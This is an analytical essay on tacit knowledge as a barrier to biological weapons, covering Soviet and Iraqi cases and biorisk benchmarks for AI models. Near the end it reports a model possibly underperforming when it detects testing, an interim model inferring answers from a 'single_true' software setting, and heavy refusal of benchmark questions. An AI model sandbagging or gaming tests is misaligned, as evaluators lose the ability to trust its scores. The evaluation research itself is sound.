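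*The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* (Vogel 2013), published in the CIA's journal, describes a London workshop in September 2012 where two speakers presented competing models. Gerald Epstein, an official at the Department of Homeland Security, described a "revolution" model, in which biotechnology becomes steadily more powerful, familiar and widely available, and hostile groups readily take it up. Paul Martin, a sociologist at the University of Sheffield, presented an "evolution" model based on case studies, some covering 20 to 30 years. Few of the innovations he studied succeeded, and those that did typically took 35 years to mature.

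The 35-year figure is a weak guide to weapons, because companies have to satisfy regulators and make a profit, and attackers don't. Vogel claims only that the patterns may be common to all the life sciences. The choice of model still affects what an analyst looks for. An analyst who expects a revolution will track journal articles, equipment and prices, while one who expects slow, uneven development will also ask who has the skills, who trained them, and whether the equipment would work in, for example, an outpost in Afghanistan.

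Vogel's two genomics cases show the limits of a purely technical reading. In one, virologists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made a virus in 2002 from commercially available materials, without natural viral parts. The Fink committee was reassured about this experiment mainly because the principle was old, whereas Vogel is reassured because knowing the principle was not enough to carry it out. One preparation worked only after the researchers had learned to recognise, by sight and other senses, when it was ready. Vogel reports that people without this skill failed to repeat the experiment even with the written protocol and free access to the materials.

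In the other case, the J. Craig Venter Institute reported in January 2008 that it had built the genome of a small bacterium. Ten researchers, with help from three specialist companies, had assembled it piece by piece over several years, checking quality at many points.

Both experiments were the first of their kind, and the first team has to solve problems that later teams can read about or pay someone else to solve. The years the Venter team needed are therefore a poor guide to how long the work would take now. The failed attempts to repeat the Stony Brook experiment are better evidence because the people who made them already had the protocol. But Vogel's article does not report how many people tried or for how long, so nobody can turn their failures into the kind of rate that Righetti's model requires.

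### Personal, communal and organisational knowledge

The skill in the Stony Brook case is an example of tacit knowledge. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, developed the idea in books published in 1958 and 1966. The sociologist Harry Collins later described how people can acquire such knowledge either through their own trial and error or by working beside someone who already has it.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) applies the idea to weapons programmes. She interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan between 2008 and 2012, according to extracts in *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's notes posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. She argues that the main obstacle is using materials and equipment, which are comparatively easy to get. Living organisms change and react to their surroundings, so working with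 them constantly raises problems that no document anticipated.

Some tacit knowledge belongs to one person and comes from years of practice. Part of it is unconscious, so an expert who writes a careful protocol can leave out something essential without knowing it. Other parts could be put into words, but people often notice that they are missing only when they work together. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a review symposium by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), contains four scholars' discussions of the book and a reply by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. Philip Egert, one of the reviewers, repeats her example of an influenza experiment that caused alarm in 2011. The experiment took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, but the published article was eight pages long.

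Communal knowledge belongs to a team. Each specialist knows part of the work, and together they can do something that none of them fully understands. If the team breaks up, the members keep their personal skills but the communal knowledge tends to disappear. Vogel notes that scholars disagree about what this knowledge consists of. Some believe that it arises only through long collaboration and can't be separated into parts. Others treat it as the sum of what the members know, which someone could take apart and reassemble. If the second view is right, an AI system competent in every member's field might replace much of a team, but it would be less useful if the knowledge came from the collaboration itself.

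Organisations also hold knowledge in their routines, their culture and the way they divide up work. A laboratory's habits, for instance, may determine whether somebody reports a mistake, and its structure determines whether the report reaches the people who could correct it. Organisations can lose this knowledge if they do not use it. Alex Spelling, another of the reviewers, retells the book's example of the US government, which had trouble in the early 2000s reproducing a foam for the nuclear warheads of Trident missiles, partly because specialists had retired. This is strong evidence that records are not enough, because the government had made the foam before and had plenty of money.

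### A weapon that took five years to move

The best-known case in this literature is the transfer of a Soviet anthrax weapon from the Russian institute that designed it to a production plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. According to *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2026), the plant received extensive protocols and samples, but its staff could not make the weapon until a team from the institute came to work with them. Adapting the process to the plant, its staff and local conditions then took three more years of experiments. The whole transfer took five years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. Staff at another plant had the same difficulty with a smallpox weapon.

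Vogel, who also studied the Kazakh plant, concludes in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* that making a militarily useful weapon takes more than money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure.

The transfer is a useful test because the receiving plant had nearly everything that a technical assessment would count. It belonged to the same state programme and had the documents, the samples and an industrial site. Its failure shows that these were not enough, but the five years are harder to interpret, because much of the delay came after the designers had arrived to fill the gaps in knowledge, while the staff were adapting an industrial process to a different plant. A small group could avoid some of that delay because it would not need to reproduce a particular military product on that scale, but it would also have no designers to call on for help.

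### What five programmes can show

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book compares five programmes, four run by states and one by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group. The figures in the table come from the extracts in *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*.

| Programme | Length | Reported spending | Her assessment of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 60 years | $35 billion (estimate) | Several established agents made into weapons; work on engineered agents stayed exploratory |
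| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | A small arsenal that largely failed to meet military requirements |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassination only |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | Failure at every stage |

She attributes these results to both internal conditions, such as management and the organisation of work, and external ones, such as political interference and money. Soviet, Iraqi and Aum leaders punished failure severely, and their staff responded by reporting false results. Iraqi leaders replaced competent scientists with party loyalists. Soviet authorities limited contact between sites to keep the programme secret, so people who had solved a problem could not tell others who faced it. In an earlier article, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*,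 Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that such factors constrain small programmes as much as large ones, and that secrecy worsens their effects.

The record looks less discouraging for would-be attackers if we count successes differently. In the symposium, the political scientist Jacques Hymans complained that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book never clearly defines success. She pointed to a footnote that defines an effective weapon as one that can cause mass casualties, and said that the Soviet Union and the United States had both achieved this. By that definition, two of the five programmes succeeded. Hymans added that South Africa's programme also did what its leaders had asked, because they wanted assassination weapons. Egert suggested including the Rajneeshees, a cult that used salmonella in Oregon in 1984. Ouagrham-Gormley had left them out because they had not tried to cause mass casualties,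 which is consistent with her definition, but an assessment of all biological attacks would have to count them.

Hymans's most serious objection concerns the accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979. He argues that it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town, yet by the book's account the Soviet military was still years away from a finished anthrax weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the release was an accident and that an agent is not a weapon until people have processed and tested it. By that definition the anthrax was not yet a weapon, but the case shows that an agent that "failed to meet military requirements" can still be extremely dangerous. It is not evidence that amateurs could produce such an agent, because the anthrax came from a large state facility.

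The effect of tacit knowledge is also difficult to separate from that of bad management. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, wondered how the Soviet programme "ever produced anything useful at all", given its problems, and concluded that it was a poor test of whether genetic engineering could lead to new weapons. A well-run group might do better with the same knowledge. Hymans suggested that the programme's size and fragmentation had helped by protecting scientists from Moscow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that some directors had overcome the system's faults, but their progress did not spread to other sites. She also cited South Africa, where scientists were free from political interference and the director used that freedom to enrich himself.

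These explanations are plausible, but the framework has so many interacting conditions that it could account for almost any outcome in five cases. Montgomery asked for a table comparing the programmes on each condition. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought this a good suggestion but feared that a table would oversimplify the argument. Without one, other researchers will find it hard to test the framework by predicting which future programmes would fail.

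The cases are also old and mostly unlike the attackers in current AI risk models. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that Aum, the only terrorist group in the book, operated more like a state than most terrorist groups do. Later research draws on the same few histories. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, for example, again examines the Soviet Union and Iraq. Small groups that tried and gave up may have left no record, so the known cases may understate how often such groups fail. If officials were right to attribute the 2001 anthrax letters to a single microbiologist, one person with years of training carried out the attack without a team. That would support the critics' emphasis on personal skill, but not the idea that every attacker needs communal knowledge.

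### How analysts came to believe in Iraq's mobile laboratories

Vogel applies the same approach to the people who write threat assessments. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies believed that the Iraqi government was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on vehicles, and Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the United Nations. In March 2005, a presidential commission on weapons intelligence reported that almost all the information had come from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Curveball was Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany.

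Vogel's explanation rests partly on how the CIA had organised its specialists. In 2001 it brought its technical weapons experts together in a centre called WINPAC. Patel's (2013) write-up of a talk by Vogel, *Kathleen M. Vogel, "Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?"*, reports that these experts worked separately from non-technical analysts. They found al-Janabi's technical account so compelling that they did not look for further confirmation.

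Technical detail can show that a story is possible but not that it is true, because a competent engineer can describe a plant that nobody has built. Patel writes that the non-technical analysts could have told their colleagues that al-Janabi was really a taxi driver. This makes the mistake of believing him sound easier to avoid than it was. By most accounts he had trained and worked as an engineer before he drove a taxi, so he knew enough to convince other engineers.

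The CIA's reporting routines made the evidence look stronger than it was. Vogel's book follows the preparation of the President's Daily Brief, a short document on current intelligence. The 2005 commission found that the briefs' headlines and repetition gave an impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources. Suppose that a report of mobile laboratories is three times as likely if the laboratories exist as if they don't. Five independent reports would multiply the odds that the laboratories exist by 3⁵, or 243, but five reports that repeat one man's story should multiply the odds only by 3.

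Secrecy then made it harder to discover that the reports had a common origin. German intelligence, which controlled al-Janabi, did not let the Americans question him directly. Some German and American officers doubted him, but few people knew about their doubts. Analysts who saw only the finished reports could judge whether the engineering made sense but had little basis for judging whether he was credible.

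Routine checks on the source might have exposed this mistake without any social science, but sociotechnical questions could have given analysts another reason for doubt. They could have asked who ran the laboratories, where the staff had trained, and how a team kept such sensitive work going in a moving vehicle. The story would have been harder to defend if nobody could answer.

At the talk, Jenna Jordan, an audience member, raised another explanation, that politics must have influenced how analysts read the information. Vogel agreed, but added that analysts were getting no new data and were presenting the same data in different ways. One case can't show how much of the error came from political pressure and how much from the way the CIA organised its work. Because this case was chosen as a failure, it also can't show how often technical analysts are right. Western intelligence had also made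 the opposite mistake, underestimating the Soviet programme until scientists defected. Analysts who gave more weight to the difficulty of the work might have avoided the error about Iraq but underestimated the Soviet programme even further.

### Vogel's proposals for intelligence agencies

Vogel proposes changing both the questions analysts ask and the people who answer them. For a new technology, she wants analysts to study how long people take to acquire the relevant know-how, how they pass it on, what prevents them from doing so, and why attempts fail. Analysts would also look for tacit knowledge that has since been written down, which would be a sign that a barrier was weakening. She recommends detailed case studies of particular people working with particular materials in particular places.

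Outsiders would then challenge the dominant technical view. Vogel calls them a red team, although they would question the analysts, not play an adversary. Permanent teams would combine technical specialists with social scientists and make them jointly responsible for the result. She takes this idea from a 2005 study for the Intelligence Science Board. In the Iraqi case, such a team would have had to agree on al-Janabi's reliability as well as his engineering.

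Vogel thought earlier reforms had strengthened only the technical side. In November 2006 the US intelligence community set up the Biological Sciences Experts Group, whose members were outside specialists in life science and weapons. The organisers hired them through a programme originally designed to bring a wider range of expertise, typically social science, into the CIA. But she found no sign that the group included any social scientists or historians.

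Vogel's proposals would be difficult to carry out on an active, secret programme. In *Article Review 54*, Baker (2016) discusses a related article by Vogel and Christine Knight, and observes that academic case studies mostly examine programmes after they have ended, when documents are available and former staff will talk. Intelligence analysts have to judge a current programme from fragments, in a work culture dominated by immediate requests. Baker suspects that academics and analysts disagree less about biotechnology than it seems, because they work at different levels of detail and with different information. Analysts could still study legitimate laboratories to learn how often skilled people fail with a new technique, which would give them a starting point for judging a hostile group.

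Margaret Kosal, who was also in the audience in 2013, saw a contradiction between wanting more technical detail in policy debates and wanting technical and non-technical analysts to work more closely together. The two aims seem compatible if the extra detail concerns how people do the technical work. For example, a policymaker who hears only that someone has built a virus from purchased materials has less technical detail than one who also hears why others couldn't repeat the work.

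### The claim that biology has been "de-skilled"

People who expect barriers to fall often argue that biology is being de-skilled, meaning that kits, machines and better instructions are replacing skills that once took years to learn. The White House similarly predicted in its 2009 strategy on biological threats that barriers of expertise and cost would continue to decline.

Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris disputed this in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014), where de-skilling is one of five "myths" they challenge. They argued that security debates treat the ambition of many synthetic biologists to make biology easier to engineer as if the field had already achieved it. In Egert's summary, *Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime* (2014), by James Revill and Catherine Jefferson, found that neglecting the sociotechnical difficulties distorts perceptions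 of the threat and leads to flawed policies for preventing the spread of weapons.

Much of this dispute depends on whether "de-skilling" refers to one step or to a whole project. A machine can make a single technique routine, but someone still has to choose the right technique, notice when the result is wrong and connect it to the next stage. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new equipment rarely automates every part of a task and that users need skill to correct its errors. People can also pay a company that has the skill, as the Venter team did, which reduces what they have to know but doesn't make biology easier in general.

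The critics' technical evidence is also dated. Vogel cites a 2009 article to support her claim that work on genes was hard to automate. Lynn Eden, who introduced the symposium, noted that a much more precise method of editing genes had appeared in 2012, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was finishing her book. Eden asked whether the book's claims would still apply, and what skill, management and equipment the new method would require. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* recommends the book as a corrective to the idea that weapons are trivially easy to make, but does not share its optimism that future progress will leave the barriers largely intact. This seems reasonable, since past failures can show that a barrier existed but not how long it will last.

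### The argument applied to AI

In her 2026 article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley places warnings about AI in a series of similar warnings about new technologies since the 1980s. She believes assessors are repeating old mistakes by treating access to instructions as if it were skill, defining tacit knowledge too narrowly, and concentrating on the first stage, the design of an agent.

She disputes the idea that AI can supply the missing skill, because beginners can't judge its advice. She cites recent experiments in which AI-generated protocols and troubleshooting advice contained critical errors that a non-expert couldn't spot. Even correct advice would remain written information, and the user would still need laboratory skills and the ability to adjust for local conditions. Experts could make better use of AI, but they would have to check its suggestions in the laboratory.

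The argument about errors is likely to weaken as models improve, and o3 had already matched top virologists on a written troubleshooting test. A user can also describe a local problem to an AI system and get a specific answer, which the staff at Stepnogorsk could not do with the Soviet protocols when the process failed on their equipment. This makes it easier to obtain some knowledge that once required a visit from an expert. An AI system doesn't help with problems that the user fails to notice or can't describe, and it doesn't replace practice.

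Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey reached a very different conclusion in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND published in 2025. They argued that AI developers underestimate the danger because they wrongly assume that weapons require tacit knowledge that words can't convey. They pointed to people who had done complex technical work without formal training, including the Norwegian extremist who made explosives for his 2011 attack. They also cited scientists' written accounts of constructing viruses as evidence that words can convey the steps. They then listed the elements of success for such work and checked whether AI models could describe them. They concluded that three models released in 2024 could accurately guide a user through making a known virus, a task similar to the Stony Brook experiment.

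The Norwegian case is a counterexample to the view that untrained people can't turn written instructions into a weapon. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley bases her argument on the unpredictability of living organisms, which explosives don't share. Brent and McKelvey also selected people who had succeeded, and we don't know how many others followed similar instructions and failed. Their test of AI models measured the quality of the guidance, while the dispute is about how well beginners can use it. Active Site's trial supports the critics, since its novices did no better with AI than without it, although the trial lasted only eight weeks and used models from mid-2025.

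In her 2026 article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers this kind of argument without naming Brent and McKelvey. She accepts that people can put some tacit knowledge into words, but she objects that analysts reduce all of it to laboratory tips and ignore unconscious skills, communal knowledge and the way an organisation works. She adds that no individual can have every form of this knowledge, and that all of them are needed to repeat past work or adapt it to a new purpose.

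That reply is convincing for a programme that wants to reproduce a Soviet weapon, but less so for a small group with a simpler aim, which may need only part of the knowledge a state programme needed. When Montgomery suggested in the symposium that hostile groups be left to waste their efforts on weapons they couldn't build, she similarly objected that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another". An AI system could be part of such a change in context. To find out, researchers would have to establish which parts of the work people can learn from words and pictures, which they can learn alone by practising, and which only from others.

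The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Brent and McKelvey complain that tests overlook the help AI gives to people who already have skills, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also thinks experts are better placed to use it. She wants researchers to observe scientists using AI in real experiments and record their problems and how they solve them. Such a study could show whether AI shortens the trial and error that made up much of the Soviet delay. It would provide less evidence about beginners, and it would not show whether a secretive group could organise itself well enough to finish the work.

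### How far assessors have accepted the critique

The clearest documented reuse comes from arms control. In 2015 the US delegation to a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, submitted a paper on tacit knowledge. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the delegation cited her research and Vogel's in the paper and urged governments to develop a common understanding of the concept so that they could assess future threats. At the same meeting, however, Switzerland proposed a committee made up only of technical experts to review new technology. Montgomery noticed that recent US defence policy gave expertise as much attention as materials and technology.

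The National Academies have accepted some of the critique's substance but not its method. The 2018 committee recognised that information is not enough when it included a factor for the requirements of actors, and the 2025 committee recognised this too when it distinguished design from production. But a rating for "expertise" doesn't show whether people have the right skills or could work together in secret. To judge that, a committee would need case studies of the kind Vogel recommends.

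Righetti's study, which cites Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, is the best documented example of reuse among studies of AI. His model partly avoids her criticism that assessors look only at the first stage, because it estimates success at later stages separately. But it counts people by their individual education and ability, and has no separate factor for whether a small group can combine its members' skills.

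*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) also treats access to information as only one part of the path to harm, and calls for research on how better information would affect the later stages. It found no evidence that the language models available at the time meaningfully increased the risk beyond what the internet already allowed. That finding concerns the models of 2024, but the call for research on those stages applies to newer models too.

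Outsiders can't fully check how well assessors of AI risk deal with tacit knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), key evidence about malicious actors, the technical bottlenecks they face and the results of safety assessments remains confidential to prevent misuse. This secrecy is justified, but the Iraqi case illustrates its danger. If only a few people can examine the evidence, a mistaken assumption about what attackers find difficult could pass unnoticed from one assessment to the next.

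Brent and McKelvey believe that AI developers have given tacit knowledge too much weight, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley believes that current assessments ignore it. They may disagree partly because they use the term differently. For example, *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which describes a set of multiple-choice questions for AI models, states that its biology questions cover some types of tacit knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot experiments. Such a question can test only what its writer could put into words. Evaluators can therefore use it to learn whether a model knows what experienced scientists tell each other, but not whether a person who reads the model's answer could do the work.

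## Bottleneck analysis and the benchmarks built on it

In bottleneck analysis, an analyst splits an effort into stages, works out where most attempts fail, and judges whether a new technology makes that stage easier. A technology that helps only with stages most people already pass changes the risk little. For example, an AI model that can explain why an experiment failed adds most to the risk if failed experiments are what usually stops people.

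### Technical hurdles in the 1993 study

The Office of Technology Assessment used this reasoning in *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* to identify where governments could usefully apply controls. The report's summary table has a column each for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and lists the hurdles under headings such as materials, staff, design knowledge, equipment and cost. The office considered a step a good place for controls if a country would find it slow or difficult without outside help. Steps that used widely available knowledge and equipment were poor candidates.

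The clearest result was for nuclear weapons, where the greatest obstacle for most countries was obtaining the nuclear material. A country could design a first weapon without high-performance computers, so the analysts thought strict export limits on these computers would matter much less than limits on the technology for making the material. They also worried about material leaking from the former Soviet Union, because a buyer could skip the hardest stage.

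They also asked whether new technology would make the hard stages easier. They thought laser enrichment of uranium might eventually do so, but that it needed considerable further development. They did not expect genetic engineering to produce microbes significantly more lethal than existing ones, though they thought it might help with other steps.

The analysts thought that finding a bottleneck left some questions open. In the table, they noted that a nuclear programme needs a wide variety of expertise and "skillful systems integration", because joining the stages together is difficult. In discussing inspections of chemical plants, they also warned that monitoring only one crucial point would let a cheat concentrate on defeating it.

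The table's main weakness is that it records whether inputs are available but not how often people succeed with them, so an analyst can easily miss a bottleneck in using them. It lists industrial microbiologists as widely available and the basic techniques as widely published, so neither looks like a bottleneck. But the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk had staff, documents and samples and still needed five years to reproduce a weapon.

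### The arithmetic of a hard stage

The 1993 study gave no probabilities, but a simple example shows why the hardest stage matters. Suppose an effort has five stages, and people pass each of four stages 90% of the time and the remaining one 5% of the time.

| Change | Calculation | Chance of passing all five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9⁴ × 0.05 | 3.3% |
| The four easy stages become certain | 1⁴ × 0.05 | 5% |
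| The hard stage rises to 0.5 | 0.9⁴ × 0.5 | 33% |

In a five-stage process, perfecting the four easier stages raises the overall chance of success by only about half, while partly improving the hard stage raises it tenfold.

Raising any stage's probability by a tenth, whether from 0.05 to 0.055 or from 0.9 to 0.99, raises the overall chance by a tenth. The hard stage matters more because it has more room to improve. Making a stage certain multiplies the overall chance by one divided by the stage's present probability, which is about 1.1 for a stage at 0.9 and 20 for a stage at 0.05.

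The calculation assumes that the stages are independent, so that passing one does not change the chance of passing another. But skill probably helps at every stage. Suppose the 5% of people who can pass the hard stage are so skilled that they never fail an easy one. The overall chance is then already 5%, and making the easy stages easier does not raise it. A new technology may also affect several stages together. If an AI system raises the chance of passing each easy stage to 0.95 and the hard one to 0.1, the overall chance rises to 8.1%, about two and a half times the original figure, although the chance of passing the hard stage only doubles. Similarly, the 1993 analysts wrote that an experienced weapons scientist could speed up a nuclear programme, mainly by steering it away from designs that would not work.

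Another assumption is that anyone who passes every stage has succeeded. If people also have to fit the stages together, and manage this only 20% of the time, the chance in the example falls from 3.3% to 0.7%. Perfecting all five stages would then raise the chance only to 20%. An evaluator who tested an AI system on each stage separately and saw perfect scores would overestimate the chance of success by a factor of five.

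The example also allows only one attempt at each stage. Someone who can try the hard stage 20 times, with a 5% chance of success each time, has a 64% chance of passing it at least once. A bottleneck that stops a group with little time or money may therefore only delay a group with more of both. A technology that makes failures cheaper or easier to recognise can matter even if it does not improve the chance of success on any single attempt.

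### How evaluators turned stages into tests

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Aidan Peppin and colleagues, describes a typical "biorisk chain" that runs from a harmful intention through an idea, biological data and a living organism to testing and release. The chain comes from the 2020 paper by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson that Righetti also cites for his model. These citations document reuse of the 2020 chain, but they do not establish a link to the 1993 table. The two schemes also differ in form, because the table lists what a state would need, while the chain follows one actor from intention to release.

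Some researchers compare a model's abilities with each step of such a chain. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) does this for ESM3, a model that predicts and designs proteins. Others write a separate test for each step. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that tested o3, has a benchmark, ABC-Bench, whose three tasks correspond to successive steps on a possible path to harm. The tasks combine biology with programming, and a computer can score the results.

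AI developers' own lists of tests follow a chain of stages less closely. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 (2025) lists trials about acquiring weapons, questions about virology and weapons knowledge, a test of evading DNA order screening, and short tasks in computational biology. Acquisition is a stage, but knowledge of virology could help at several stages, and computational biology is a type of work rather than a stage. This makes it hard to multiply the results together or see which stages the tests leave out.

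The tests also tend to cover the parts of the work that people can do on a computer or in writing. The 2025 National Academies committee judged that physical production was still a significant bottleneck. No written test measures production directly, so evaluators use questions about laboratory problems instead.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes TroubleshootingBench. To build it, scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online, introduced realistic mistakes, and wrote three questions about each procedure. OpenAI compares models with the 80th percentile of 12 other experts, a score of 36.4%. With so few experts, that percentile depends on the scores of one or two of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for questions it refused to answer. If the first figure counts refusals as wrong,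 the gap implies that the model refused about a quarter of the questions.

Gryphon Scientific, the contractor that carried out the 2016 gain-of-function analysis, later took part in three of the four early studies of language models that Peppin and colleagues list, those for RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its involvement in both does not show that these teams copied their stages from the older analysis.

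### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known substitute for laboratory work is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released in April 2025. Fifty-seven virologists helped develop its 322 questions, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people involved in the work. Many questions come from practical problems the virologists met in their own experiments, and many include an image. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks model scores, says a typical question presents an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The writers designed the questions to be hard to answer from a web search, and other experts reviewed them. The test leaves out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material.

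The developers compared the models with virologists, who answered questions in their own specialities that they had not written or reviewed. The virologists averaged 22.1%, which is better than it sounds because SecureBio's multiple-choice format requires selecting every correct answer and no wrong one. With five true-or-false statements, for example, there are 32 possible combinations, so random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

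When the test was released, GPT-4o did better than 53% of the experts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than 75%, and o3 did better than 95%. A year later, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% and outperformed every expert who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives OpenAI's next flagship a score of about 54%. OpenAI reports that SecureBio's result for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was 57.8%, the highest SecureBio had seen.

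The Astra figure leaves out questions the model refused, which can make models hard to compare. On SecureBio's related test about human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 had a higher adjusted score than GPT-5.5 but refused more than 90% of the questions. The few it answered may well have been easier than the rest. Rankings also vary between tests. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in virology but scored lower on SecureBio's test of rare specialist knowledge, with 61.6% against Sol's 67.6%.

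Most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk quickly became too easy for AI, but Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* names the virology test as an exception. The test can still distinguish between models, since the best score is below 60%. It is less useful for comparing models with people now that several models have outscored every expert who took it.

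Even a very high test score cannot simply be treated as the probability of passing a stage in a bottleneck calculation. If it could, a virologist with the average score of 22.1% who met three problems like those on the test during a project would solve all three only about 1% of the time. Virologists finish projects because they can repeat an experiment, ask a colleague or try another approach. The test measures whether someone can immediately give the right answer to a question chosen for its difficulty, and how that relates to finishing a project is unknown.

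### What a high score means

Benchmark developers know that benchmarks are a substitute for better evidence. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks them above theoretical arguments and below laboratory trials, with an actual attack as the strongest evidence. The reasons for using benchmarks are mainly practical. A benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a large enough laboratory trial costs millions. Rerunning a benchmark costs much less, so evaluators can test each new model before its release, whereas researchers might repeat a trial once a year.

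SecureBio also argues that benchmarks can rule a danger out. If a model does badly on a suitable test despite serious efforts to get the best from it, evaluators can be more confident that it does not create the corresponding risk. Bottleneck analysis supports this argument because, when every stage is necessary, the overall chance of success can't be higher than the chance of passing any one stage. A beginner who needs an AI system's help with a stage will fail if the system can't give it. A high score on a test of one stage doesn't guarantee success, because the beginner may still fail at another.

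The argument works only if the user depends on the model for that stage. A trained scientist may not need its help, and a beginner may find help elsewhere. The argument also assumes that the test showed the model's full ability. SecureBio warns that scores usually understate ability, because a determined user might give a model better tools or extra training. A model might also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. Wrongly declaring a model safe could do far more harm than a false alarm, so a low score needs more checking than a high one.

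OpenAI reasons in this way when it tests for its highest level of biological capability. It asks models to predict the results of laboratory experiments, three of them unpublished, and treats success as a sign of ability in biological design. Astra fell below the threshold on all four tests, scoring 0.42 on one where the threshold was 0.75. But OpenAI says the thresholds for the three newest tests were hard to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Any conclusion that Astra lacks this ability therefore still depends on expert opinion about which score would be worrying.

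OpenAI also found a fault in an earlier test, in which models had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The testers had deliberately not told the models that there was only one right answer. Some interim versions inferred this from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true", which nobody could have detected from the scores alone. OpenAI retired the test, partly because of this clue.

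In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin and colleagues object to drawing conclusions about risk from tests of isolated steps. They argue that better information can't cause harm until someone has made and released a biological agent, which takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill. In 2024 they knew of no empirical study that connected access to information through a language model with these later steps. They call for "whole-chain risk analysis" that follows an AI system's effect through every stage. They also want evaluators to pay more attention to models built or trained for particular biological tasks.

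Their objection applies clearly to the strongest claims for the virology test. AI Frontiers argues that publicly available AI virologists raise the risk "by orders of magnitude", because a skill once limited to a few hundred top virologists could become available to hundreds of millions of people. This equates access to a model that answers questions well with having the skill. It also assumes that people who gain the skill will pass all the other stages.

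Active Site's laboratory trial is the best available check on that assumption. By the time of the trial in mid-2025, o3 had outperformed 95% of the virologists on the test, but novices with AI did not complete the core laboratory tasks significantly more often than novices with only the internet. This is strong evidence against using a virology score to measure how much beginners gain. It is weaker evidence about trained scientists, who took no part in the trial, and about the models of late 2026.

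The objection is weaker as a reason to do without benchmarks. No one can ethically test the whole chain, so a whole-chain analysis has to combine evidence about separate parts. Benchmarks can supply some of that evidence if someone studies how the parts fit together. The two sides also partly agree. SecureBio concedes that the link between scores and potential harm is "poorly understood", and Peppin and colleagues want better tests, including tests of models specialised for biology.

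SecureBio proposes to connect laboratory trials with benchmarks by recording where participants get stuck and what the AI system tells them. Evaluators would then check whether a benchmark contains the same kind of problem and whether newer models solve it. If benchmark scores predicted trial results, evaluators could run a few expensive trials and use cheaper benchmarks for most of their testing. But the scores could become less predictive as models improve. Once AI had eased the stage where most people failed, a different stage would become the bottleneck, and further gains on the old benchmark would no longer predict greater success.

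### AI agents that operate biological tools

Specialised biological models, such as those that design proteins, are difficult to use without training. A user has to choose the right tool, prepare the data, often write some code and interpret the output. AI agents, which are language models that can run software and carry out several steps by themselves, might remove this barrier.

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested seven language models on this stage. Many of the models scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, such as designing a protein. All seven did worse when they had to choose a tool for a realistic project. This is some evidence of the integration problem, because knowing what each tool does was not enough to decide where it belonged in a larger project.

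Lee and colleagues then had agents operate two tools on simple tasks. The agents could run both, but most could not do so every time. They often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes when working alone, not because they lacked biological knowledge. The researchers also varied the amount of biological detail in the instructions to imitate users with different levels of expertise. More detail did not reliably help, so even an expert might find it hard to predict what an agent needs to be told.

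The models from commercial developers often refused risky tasks, which makes their abilities harder to measure. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then completed part of it as an "alternative". An evaluator who counts every refusal as a failure would miss this partial help.

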